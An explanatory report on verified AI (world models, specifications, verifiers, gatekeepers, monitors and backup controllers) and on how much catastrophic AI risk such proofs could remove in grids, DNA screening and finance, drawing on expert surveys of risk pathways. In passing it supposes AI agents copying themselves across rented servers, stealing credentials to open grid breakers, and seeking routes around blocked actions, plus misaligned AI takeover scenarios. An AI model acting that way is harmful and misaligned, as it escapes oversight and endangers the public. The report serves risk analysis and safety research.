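# How much catastrophic AI risk passes through high-stakes deployments that verified AI could run

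## Verified AI, high-stakes deployments and what a share of risk means

Verified AI is AI that its operators deploy with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated safety requirement, for instance that the voltage on a power network never drops below a given level. The proof holds within a stated model of the system's surroundings. Anyone with the proof and a small checking program can confirm it without trusting the AI or the company that built it.

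Almost all AI in use today lacks such a proof. Developers of general-purpose systems, such as models and agents that can both write code and draft contracts, test their products and fix the faults they find. Some researchers want a stricter rule for settings where one failure could kill many people or wreck an economy, such as power grids, biological laboratories and payment systems. Proofs are expensive and limit an AI to the task they describe, so verified AI may never compete with general-purpose systems in ordinary work.

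That restriction raises the question of how much of the total danger verified AI could remove if only high-stakes settings used it. Someone who uses AI to design a pathogen may have to order DNA from a laboratory that follows the rule, while an AI agent that copies itself across rented servers might never interact with a grid, a laboratory or a bank. The answer depends on what the proof guarantees and on what counts as a catastrophe.

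### World model, specification, verifier, gatekeeper

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought several older lines of research under one definition. The system it defines has three components, and balancing a power grid shows what each one does. Grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment, and they keep spare plants running in case a generator fails. Britain's National Grid spends more than £3 billion a year on this (Dalrymple, *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, 2025). An AI controller might waste less by choosing every few minutes which plants to turn up or down and when to charge batteries.

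The *world model* is the mathematical description of the surroundings that the proof relies on. For a grid, it would contain equations for the flow of power through each line, how fast each plant can change its output, and how the frequency falls when a generator goes offline. It also has to cover what engineers do not know. They can attach probabilities to uncertainties for which they have good records, such as errors in wind forecasts. When there are no records, as with the behaviour of several million households in an unprecedented heatwave, Dalrymple and colleagues let the model include a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and the proof must hold for all of them.

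The *specification* is the formal statement of what the system must not do, or of how probable a harm may be. A power grid's specification might set a minimum voltage and a minimum number of minutes of backup power. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives the example of an upper bound on the chance that the AI controller injures someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing. Without the comparison to doing nothing, a controller could fail the test because of a storm that would have cut the power anyway.

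The *verifier* checks that the controller satisfies the specification within the world model. Checking a proof takes little effort, even when finding it takes an enormous amount. Engineers can therefore use a powerful AI they don't trust to search for proofs, since a false proof would fail the check. Dalrymple and colleagues put the length of a checking program at a few hundred lines. They rank verifiers on eleven levels, from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing and automated attempts to provoke failures fill the lower and middle levels. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees, of which the top two involve a checkable proof in the strict sense.

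The *gatekeeper* stands between the AI and the machinery and lets an action through only with evidence that the action meets the specification. Suppose the controller's next step is to shut down a gas plant and cover the gap from batteries. The command comes with a certificate, a record of the proof that voltage and reserves will stay within bounds under every level of demand and every equipment failure that the world model allows. If the certificate passes the check, the command goes out to the plant. If it fails, a backup controller takes over, probably using something close to today's cautious dispatch rules, which waste more energy but come with a firmer guarantee across a wider range of situations. Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup because a grid's controller, like a moving car's, can't simply be switched off. A monitor also compares readings from the network with the world model's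 predictions, so that the backup can step in when the model stops fitting. *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that Ammann rewrote for ARIA in May 2026, keeps this arrangement and treats the main controller, monitor and backup as one composite that engineers certify together.

*GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents that operate mission-critical infrastructure, requires an independent check on every consequential action and a human who can override the system. It does not rely on the controller to report when it is unsure, because a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered, and its confidence score has the same blind spots as the model itself.

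### Where the guarantee ends

A proof about a grid applies only to the equations engineers wrote to model it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on the effect of errors in that model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the real system keeps to its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so the lower bound for a full year is about 90% if ε is one in a million and 35% if ε is one in a hundred thousand. The actual probability may be higher, because a wrong model will often do no damage. Dalrymple proposes matching the standard of nuclear power, which has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure a year. The formula alone would guarantee that only if the model erred less than about once in a billion decisions, so much of the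 assurance has to come from the monitor and the backup.

The specification can also be wrong. A rule that voltage must stay above a minimum is easy to write, but a controller could satisfy it by cutting off a city district in a cold spell unless the specification forbids that. Such gaps matter more with stronger optimisers, because a measure that tracks safety well in normal operation can stop tracking it once a system optimises hard for the measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Attackers have also broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips that run them.

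A further limit comes from the theory of computation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithmic guardrail can both block every dangerous program and pass every harmless one, if "dangerous" describes what programs do and applies to some programs but not others. The same reasoning rules out any finite blacklist as a complete defence. Despite the paper's title, the theorem does not rule out a gatekeeper that blocks every action lacking a proof of safety. Such a gatekeeper may also block harmless actions, so the wasteful backup runs more often than strictly necessary. The theorem also concerns arbitrary programs. An instruction to turn down one power plant is much simpler than the code a general-purpose agent might write and run, which is one good reason to try verification on the grid before trying it on the agent.

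### Why supporters begin with critical settings

The focus on a few settings follows from where specifications are easiest to write and where buyers most want them. It was not part of the original idea, since Dalrymple and colleagues expected verified systems to remain competitive with unverified ones. To verify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to formalise "harmful" for every conversation and build a world model that covers much of human life. For a grid controller, they would have to specify only a few dozen quantities and their limits.

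Testing is also weakest where a single failure would be intolerable. Dalrymple imagines a controller that has passed trials for equipment faults in many kinds of weather, then faces an overheating transformer, an unexpected heatwave and a sudden loss of solar power at once, a combination no trial had covered. Past trials can bound the chance of such a coincidence only if they resemble future conditions, and an attacker will look for untested cases.

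Operators seem to share the worry. According to *SAGEflex*, a University of Oxford project on grid control, system operators have not adopted AI methods that perform well elsewhere because those methods lack safety guarantees. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries within a decade, too many for a central computer to schedule one by one. A proof of safety might open this market to AI, whereas an advertising agency has little reason to pay for one. Dalrymple sets aside entertainment, media, advertising and sales as areas where reliability counts for less. In the interim, his plan for international cooperation calls for verified systems to yield only something over 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, so even a successful programme might leave much AI use uncovered.

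The settings that come up again and again fall into a few groups:

- Utilities: power grids, water supply, dams, nuclear plants and telecommunications.
- Biology: the screening of DNA orders, drug manufacture and medical devices.
- Transport: aircraft, road vehicles and traffic control.
- Computing: data centres, and the software on which the other groups depend.
- Finance and the state: automated financial systems and military command, which *Governable AI* (2025) places beside critical infrastructure as points where a superhuman AI could do irreversible damage.

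The last group fits poorly with the rest. Dalrymple chose his first application areas by asking, among other things, whether scientists already understand the system in principle, whether it is predictable, and whether better control would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Grid dispatch easily meets these criteria. Military command is not on his list or on Ammann's longer one from 2026, which covers finance mainly through smart contracts, programs that move money on a blockchain. Supporters who build verified AI therefore list applications that are tractable, while people who fear catastrophe list those that are dangerous. A proposal deserves scrutiny if it uses the grid to show that verified AI is feasible and the armed forces to show that it is important.

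### What counts as a catastrophe

Risk analysts usually multiply an event's probability by its size. *Expected catastrophe* is the sum of these products over all the catastrophic events that AI might cause in a given period. A pathway is a causal route, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and its *weight* is its fraction of that sum. It is hard to say which events are large enough to include.

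Surveys of experts use very different thresholds for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, has one question about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and another about the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start, which today would mean over 800 million. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a threshold between these two in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 experts about outcomes with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Dalrymple and colleagues refer to the most extreme outcomes, citing warnings of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control over their future.

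| Size of event | Who uses it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute | To 2050 |
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | Saeri and colleagues | 2025 to 2030 |
| Over 10% of people alive die within five years | Forecasting Research Institute | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Dalrymple and colleagues | None given |

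The $100 billion and the 50 deaths are not equally severe. Equating them values each death at $2 billion, whereas equating $100 billion with a million deaths values each at $100,000. On Saeri and colleagues' severity scale, 50 deaths would fall two bands below catastrophic, while $100 billion marks the edge of the top band. They concede that their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that an authoritarian regime nobody could ever remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

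Whether a grid failure counts as catastrophic depends on the threshold chosen. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours, in the worst power failure in either country's history. Dalrymple reports at least eight deaths and damage in the billions of euros. An exact repeat caused by an AI controller would fall below even the lowest threshold in the table.

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI has a 20% chance of causing a blackout that kills 1,000 people and a 0.5% chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 100 million. If every event above 50 deaths counts the same, the blackout accounts for nearly 98% of the risk. If events are weighted by deaths, the blackout contributes 200 expected deaths and the pandemic 500,000, so the blackout's share falls to 0.04%. If only events with at least a million deaths count, its share is zero. A claim that a certain percentage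 of AI risk runs through infrastructure therefore has no clear meaning unless its author says what size of event it covers and whether larger events count for more.

### Source, passage and target

A *designated deployment* is a setting that regulators designate as high-stakes and where they could require verified AI. It can be involved in a catastrophe in three ways, and verified AI helps directly in only two of them.

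A deployment is the *source* when its own AI causes the harm. For example, an unverified grid controller could misjudge a heatwave, shut down the wrong plants and black out a region for weeks. A proof applies more directly to this case than to any other, because it is about the system that fails.

A deployment is the *passage* when the harmful act must go through it, even if the plan began elsewhere. Suppose a terrorist uses a general-purpose chatbot to choose a dangerous virus, then orders the DNA from a company that makes it to order. If the company's screening system rejects every sequence above a conservative bound on risk, the plan stalls. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch this kind of screening as one application. Its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease, which is much harder than relating generators to voltage, and Dalrymple and colleagues admit that physics alone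 cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic to people.

It is the *target* when the harm occurs there but starts elsewhere. An AI agent on a rented server steals an engineer's password, gets into the grid's network and opens the circuit breakers directly. The blackout is as bad as before, but the balancing AI had no part in it, so even a flawless proof about that AI would not have prevented it.

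The *direct share* of catastrophe is the fraction that starts in or passes through a designated deployment. It excludes cases where the deployment is only a target. Formally verified software could make the grid's network harder to break into, but that effect is indirect because it doesn't come from the verified AI that runs the deployment.

Small engineering details can move a case from one role to another. If the intruder's commands to the breakers had to go through the same gatekeeper as the controller's, the gatekeeper might refuse them, and the grid would be a passage. Headlines about attacks on infrastructure rarely include this detail, and surveys seldom cover it. For example, the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues named finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, but vulnerability is about where harm lands, so their answers don't show how often an AI inside a bank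 would be the cause.

### From a share to a reduction

Suppose someone has established that half of a pathway runs through designated deployments. Verified AI will remove less than half of it, and a formula shows how much less:

Risk removed = Σ w × s × a × e × (1 − d)

The sum runs over the pathways, and each pathway has its own five numbers.

- w is the pathway weight, its fraction of all expected AI catastrophe.
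- s is the fraction of the pathway in which a designated deployment is source or passage.
- a is the fraction of those deployments that adopt verified AI.
- e is the chance that verification stops the harm where operators have adopted it.
- d is *displacement*, the fraction of blocked attempts that succeed by another route.

If a pathway carries 30% of the risk, and s is 0.5, a is 0.6, e is 0.8 and d is 0.5, total expected catastrophe falls by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. Out of 200 would-be catastrophes of equal size on this pathway, 100 involve a designated deployment. A verified system is in place for 60 of those and stops 48. Half of the 48 then happen by some other route, so 24 of the 200 never occur. That is 12% of the pathway's risk, and 12% of 30% is 3.6%.

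In this example, verification removes only about a quarter of the 15 points, or half the pathway, that s alone would suggest. The product w × s is a ceiling, which verified AI would reach only if every operator adopted it, no proof ever failed and nobody found a way round it. With s still at 0.5, an optimist who sets a at 0.9, e at 0.95 and d at 0.1 gets 11.5 points, while a pessimist who sets them at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 gets less than half a point. Two people can therefore agree on how much risk passes through grids and laboratories and still differ by a factor of about 25 on how much of it verification would remove.

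Adoption depends partly on politics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless the world implements them, and Ammann concluded in 2026 that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. Counting the sites that adopt can also overstate the protection. If 60% of DNA companies install verified screening, an attacker who knows which ones they are will order from the other 40%. The multiplication is exact only when each factor is a fraction of the harm that remains after the previous one, so *a* has to be a share of the risk rather than of the sites. Similarly, *e* has to describe performance on the heatwaves and novel pathogens that would cause the deaths. World models are least reliable in those cases, so an average over routine days will overstate *e*. Pathways also overlap, so adding them can count the same risk twice. For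 example, an AI agent that tries to seize power may do it with a cyberattack.

Displacement differs between accidents and attacks. When a gatekeeper stops a controller from making a fatal mistake, this does not cause the same mistake on another grid, so d is close to zero. But if one company refuses a person who wants to release a pathogen, he can try a supplier in a country without the rule, or buy a machine and make the DNA himself. The word "must" in the definition of a passage applies only to his current plan, which he can change. For deliberate acts, d falls only where every alternative is closed, or so slow and expensive that most people give up. A capable AI agent that pursues a harmful goal belongs with the attacker here, perhaps more so, because it can search for other routes faster than a person can. The same s of 0.5 therefore allows a much larger reduction in risk in a pathway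 made up of accidents than in one made up of deliberate attempts.

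## How forecasters divide the risk among causes

The formula for risk removed begins with pathway weights, and the evidence for those weights is opinion. No AI has yet caused a catastrophe on any of the scales in use, so researchers must ask people what they expect. A survey designed to produce weights would specify one size of event and one period, list causes that don't overlap, and have each respondent divide 100% among them. The survey that came closest to this dates from August 2020. Since then, researchers have asked about causes in other ways, and about events ranging from 50 deaths to human extinction.

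### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The Forecasting Research Institute used the lowest threshold. It regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In its survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert put the chance of such an event by the end of 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031.

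Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

This survey result is the most favourable to the case for verified AI in critical settings. When an AI makes a mistake in running a grid, the harm comes from that deployment. Armies and vehicles are also specific settings where someone could, at least in principle, require a proof. Only cyberattacks and deliberate weaponisation can easily start from any rented server.

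The ranking is still weak evidence about how to weight the causes. It reflects how commonly forecasters expected each cause, without percentages, and doesn't account for how large each event would be.

Financial losses alone can also meet the threshold, and losses from cybercrime are heading towards that scale. Losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. These are yearly totals of many separate crimes, and many respondents expected deception to be a primary driver, so the totals are weak evidence about a single attack on a power network. They may still help explain why forecasters think of cyberattacks when they have to imagine a $100 billion event.

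### A million deaths, or the same money

Saeri and colleagues kept the same financial threshold for a catastrophe but raised the death threshold to a million. From September to November 2025 they ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may change their minds. For each of 24 risks on which they claimed expertise, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new precautions, and once assuming that both take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. The panel's probability of catastrophe is the average number of points given to the catastrophic level.

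| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | 95% interval | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

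The intervals overlap too much to show whether weapons carry more risk than power centralisation. The categories overlap too. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm that follows from what an AI can do, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself, whether the cause is a user, a misaligned system or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a tool for mass harm. An AI that helps someone make a pathogen belongs in both categories, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. "Competitive dynamics" means the pressure on companies and states to release AI before it is safe, which makes other routes to catastrophe more likely but is hardly a route of its own.

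Turning these percentages into pathway weights would therefore be a mistake. Participants put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more and the other six above 5%, so the percentages add up to at least 210%. Dividing by that total would give weapons and cyberattacks a weight of at most 10%, but that weight depends on how many risks the list names. Merging the several social risks into one would raise it without any change in participants' beliefs.

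The total risk is also uncertain, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a joint probability. They expect the outcomes to be correlated. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 89% or higher if the 24 risks were independent, and 21.5% if every other risk were only an aspect of dangerous capabilities.

A comparison with the other panel also casts doubt on the level of the estimates. If the median expert's one chance in four by 2031 is conditional on the event ever happening, as the wording suggests, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave roughly a 16% chance (0.62 × 0.25) that AI will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by then. The Delphi participants gave a higher probability to a single category, even though their deadline was a year earlier and their threshold for deaths was far higher. Part of the gap exists because only the Delphi survey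 counts intangible harms. Another part probably exists because its participants rated only the risks they specialised in, and specialists in a risk tend to rate extreme outcomes as likelier than superforecasters do. The Saeri and colleagues study therefore compares the views of 120 people on dangerous capabilities with those of 84 on weapons and cyberattacks and 34 on environmental harm, and these groups may not be equally pessimistic. When all participants chose their top three concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities fell to joint fourth with 21.6%.

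The study's forecasts of mass harm cover more than deaths. Its scale has ten columns, only one of which is physical harm, and the instructions published by MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told participants to use the highest level that any column reached. An economic loss of $100 billion with no deaths was enough, as was the lasting collapse of democracy worldwide. Readers can easily miss this in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), which reported a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions".

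The full scale used by Saeri and colleagues has a column for infrastructure damage, which gives "multiple countries without power" as an example of the catastrophic level. Read literally, that example covers the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which came nowhere near a million deaths or $100 billion. But the column's general description of that level, continental to global collapse, doesn't fit the blackout. Two careful participants could have placed the same event on different levels, and readers couldn't tell from the published averages.

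The last column of the table shows that the weights also depend on what governments and companies do in the meantime. If they take pragmatic precautions, the weight on competitive dynamics drops from 17% to 7%, while environmental harm, dangerous capabilities and weapons each get 12%. Inequality and unemployment get 11%. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment are gradual, and attaching a proof to a controller could not stop them. Counting them in the total of expected catastrophe therefore lowers the share that verified AI could reach.

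### A tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel a second question, about the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances.

| Median expert's probability that AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
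| Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts thought the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was 12 to 62 times as likely by 2050 as the larger event. The institute's summary ranks causes only for the smaller event. This is the largest gap in the evidence on pathway weights, because the same people answered both questions within the same three weeks, so a ranking for each event would have shown directly whether the causes differ.

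Forecasters' written reasons are more about the pace of change than about how a catastrophe would happen. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves politics and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller events to prompt protective rules first. If those forecasters are right, the largest events will have different causes from the smaller ones, because a fatal error in a grid controller is the kind of event that leads to an inquiry and a new rule, while an attack or takeover that succeeds at the first attempt gives no such warning.

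Respondents also disagreed about which catastrophes to blame on AI. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI assuming rapid progress, and about 30% assuming slow progress. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI threats as large separate risks. Under the first view, most future wars and pandemics would count as AI catastrophes, so the weights of military command and biological laboratories would rise even if AI's role there did not change.

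In an earlier tournament, which the institute reported in July 2023, AI specialists gave a median 12% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it causes extinction. Superforecasters gave 2.1% and 0.4%. If ratios of medians are a fair guide, about a quarter of catastrophes on this scale would end in extinction by the specialists' estimates, and about a fifth by the superforecasters'. The groups disagreed much less about this share than about the level of risk, where their estimates differed by a factor of more than five.

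### Extinction and permanent loss of control

The August 2020 survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to divide 100% of the probability among five scenarios and "other". In three of the scenarios, misaligned AI systems took control of the future, and the other two were war and deliberate misuse.

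The median for each of the five scenarios lay between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" received 20%. These figures don't work as weights, because medians of separate answers don't have to add up. The median respondent gave 50% to the three misalignment scenarios combined, although their separate medians add up to 37.5% at most. The similar medians also came from combining the answers of people who disagreed sharply. 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, while every scenario had at least one supporter who gave it 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

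The researchers gave these answers more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and 69% had already lowered their probability for the classic scenario of a single superintelligent system since entering the field. The survey's definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Its organisers confirmed that this includes a disaster that a good AI would have prevented, so a respondent who took the wording literally might have put a nuclear war that didn't involve AI under "other".

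A comparable group answered new questions in February 2026, before a summit of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk. The 59 who agreed to publish their answers gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with a mean of 34% and a range of 5% to 95%. They did not divide that figure among causes, but they did rate where the field should spend more or less effort, on a scale from −2 to +2. Takeover by people using AI, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

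The question was about where additional effort should go, so the answers don't show that these experts now fear dictators more than misaligned AI. A person can believe that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk and still want the extra money to go elsewhere because many researchers already work on misalignment. One respondent explained that the scores reflected neglect more than importance. Another wanted less work on AI-enabled bioterrorism because security services would probably handle it. The slight preference for less work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from respondents who expect human-level AI after 2032, while those who expect it sooner leaned towards more. The group is also far from neutral, since its members had already concluded that existential risk deserves their careers.

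Outright disempowerment is hard to survey because people don't agree on what it is. The International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI differ on which outcomes count as loss of control and on when those outcomes are expected. Several respondents to the 2026 survey treated extinction and disempowerment separately, and one put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

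The definition of catastrophe can exclude a whole pathway. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The project defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a future in which AI systems seize power, run a flourishing economy and leave billions of people alive without any influence. The two groups' estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. When the question covered a thousand years and included major population decline and very low well-being, the gap narrowed to 10 points, with sceptics at 30% and the worried group at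 40%.

Every question that counts deaths leaves out seizures of power by people. The closest question in the 2026 panel is how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. Two are today, China and Russia, and the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. But assuming rapid AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten will also turn authoritarian. That is five times the probability they gave, on the same assumption, to a tenth of humanity dying by 2050. This doesn't give seizure of power five times the weight, because a country can recover from authoritarian rule and the question counts authoritarian governments whether or not AI brought them about.

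Language models gave the most lopsided answer about causes. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026 a survey question on extinction or permanent disempowerment, and had each choose one primary cause from four. They chose rogue AI in 88% of answers, a race between competitors in 10%, organisational failures in 1% and malicious use in almost none.

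This result describes language models and adds no evidence about catastrophe. Kauk warns that the answers probably echo training data, including published polls of experts, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The format also exaggerates agreement. If every model gave rogue AI a 40% weight and the other three causes 20% each, all 241 would still choose rogue AI, and the published share would be 100%. A chatbot asked to estimate pathway weights would probably show the same lean towards takeover.

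### No survey asks where the harm begins

The direct share depends less on the weight of each pathway than on how much of it starts in or passes through a grid, laboratory, bank or army. None of these surveys asked about that. Saeri and colleagues note that the heading "weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from state programmes for autonomous weapons to lone criminals with off-the-shelf tools. The risk from autonomous weapons starts in a military deployment, and bioterrorism may pass through a DNA company, but in many cyberattacks the infrastructure is only the target. The 21% under this heading could therefore fall almost entirely inside the direct share or almost entirely outside it.

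Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, attributed this category's high rank to AI's aptitude for coding, pattern recognition and putting information together, according to MIT Sloan. His mention of coding suggests that the mixture includes cyberattacks, the part of the category where the direct share is probably smallest.

The same participants rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are, and rated information, finance and national security highest. The sector definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* make it hard to connect these ratings with critical settings. They group utilities with shops, warehouses and transport, so power grids have no rating of their own. They also group biotechnology companies with technology and social research organisations. "Information" includes film studios and publishers as well as telecommunications,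 and participants rated it extremely vulnerable to disinformation and loss of privacy, which don't involve control of a network. Only finance and the armed forces correspond to settings where supporters of verified AI might ask for proofs. Finance scored high partly for failures of AI systems themselves, so some participants may have been thinking of harm caused by a bank's own AI.

Participants in Saeri and colleagues' study assigned the main responsibility for nearly every risk to developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators. The researchers argue that for dangerous capabilities, weapons and misalignment, the model itself directly enables the harm, and that measures by deployers or users would come too late or be too small to prevent the worst of it. If they are right, a rule confined to critical settings would miss most of the risk at this scale.

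The survey data support this less firmly than the argument implies. Participants judged who should act and who has the skill and influence to do so. They did not compare measures, and the researchers concede they did not ask which would work. A government would also be acting on its responsibility if it ordered every DNA company to install verified screening. Safeguards at a few gateways might well come in time against a pathogen but too late against an AI agent that has already copied itself.

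One of the 59 respondents to the 2026 survey of safety leaders came closest to an answer, suggesting that information security, biosecurity and nuclear security were the ways to avoid takeover. If so, a hostile AI would need to get through a few guarded places, and a large part of the takeover pathway would count towards the direct share. No forecaster has put a number on this.

### The leading cause at each size

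Put in order of size, the answers appear to move from failures in particular settings to loss of control over AI in general.

| Size of event | Who answered | Period | Causes in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | Panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | To 2050 | Errors in critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks |
| A million deaths, $100 billion or intangible equivalent | Participants of Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | 2025 to 2030 | Dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks |
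| A tenth of humanity | Panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | No ranking published |
| Existential catastrophe | 75 researchers, 2020 | None given | Three misalignment scenarios, with half the probability |

Some of this movement comes from how the surveys were designed. The researchers surveyed in 2020 worked in a field that had developed around misalignment, and infrastructure failure was not among the scenarios they were offered, so they could only have counted it under "other". The surveys also cover different time horizons. A five-year window favours harms that present systems can already do, whereas the takeover scenarios need systems that may not exist until later. Opinions vary widely even within one panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the institute's panel, found that across all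 its questions about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The first two rows allow a better test, because both thresholds include the same $100 billion. The Delphi heading closest to a faulty grid controller is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers AI that performs unreliably, especially in critical applications. It had many informed raters, with 127 participants claiming expertise, but it is not among the five risks with the highest severity. If the two panels think alike, infrastructure errors rank first in the other survey because of accidents that kill more than 50 people but far fewer than a million. The panels may not think alike, and the headings differ, but the result is consistent with local failures usually staying within the network where they start.

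How much this matters depends on whether the estimate counts events or deaths. The lower of the two expert estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity is killed by 2050 is 1%, which assumes slow progress. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so even a 1% chance implies at least 8 million expected deaths. To contribute as much, the events behind the 62% would have to kill an average of about 13 million people each, some 260,000 times the threshold, and few power grid errors could do that.

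The 2026 panel is good evidence that infrastructure errors deserve one of the largest weights if every event above 50 deaths counts equally. If events are weighted by the number of deaths instead, the weight on infrastructure errors depends almost entirely on whether they can escalate and kill hundreds of millions of people, and the surveys contain no forecast of that. For these larger events, an analyst has to rely on arguments about each mechanism. The 2020 answers are a weak and dated reason to put takeover first.

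## Failures of AI running power grids, laboratories and financial systems

Proofs reduce risk most directly where the AI running a grid, market or laboratory would itself make the fatal mistake, and almost none of the risk they remove there moves elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel ranked errors in critical infrastructure among the most likely causes of the smallest catastrophes. Whether such errors can also cause much larger catastrophes depends on how a failure would spread and what has limited comparable failures in the past.

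### Advice and closed-loop control

Most AI in these settings forecasts demand, flags suspicious payments or otherwise advises a person, who decides what to do. Under closed-loop control, software sends commands directly to the machinery and receives the next readings, with no person in between. Systems that follow fixed rules have controlled parts of grids and markets this way for decades. Relays disconnect an overloaded line in a fraction of a second, and trading programs send their own orders. Closed-loop control by systems that learned their behaviour from data is newer, and few operators had adopted it by late 2026.

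ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for control-room staff in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Britain's operator, NESO, set out to build Volta, a control-room prototype with the same supporting role (*AI First design discovery and prototyping*). Yu's *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026), written for the British government, draws on about 80 survey responses and more than 40 interviews. She found that companies already use AI to forecast, plan maintenance and help control more decentralised networks, but only in parts of the system. Autonomous operation of grid functions within set limits was "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today". Her full review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, which the government published in September 2026, recommends clear governance for increasing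 autonomy, so she expects autonomous operation to develop further.

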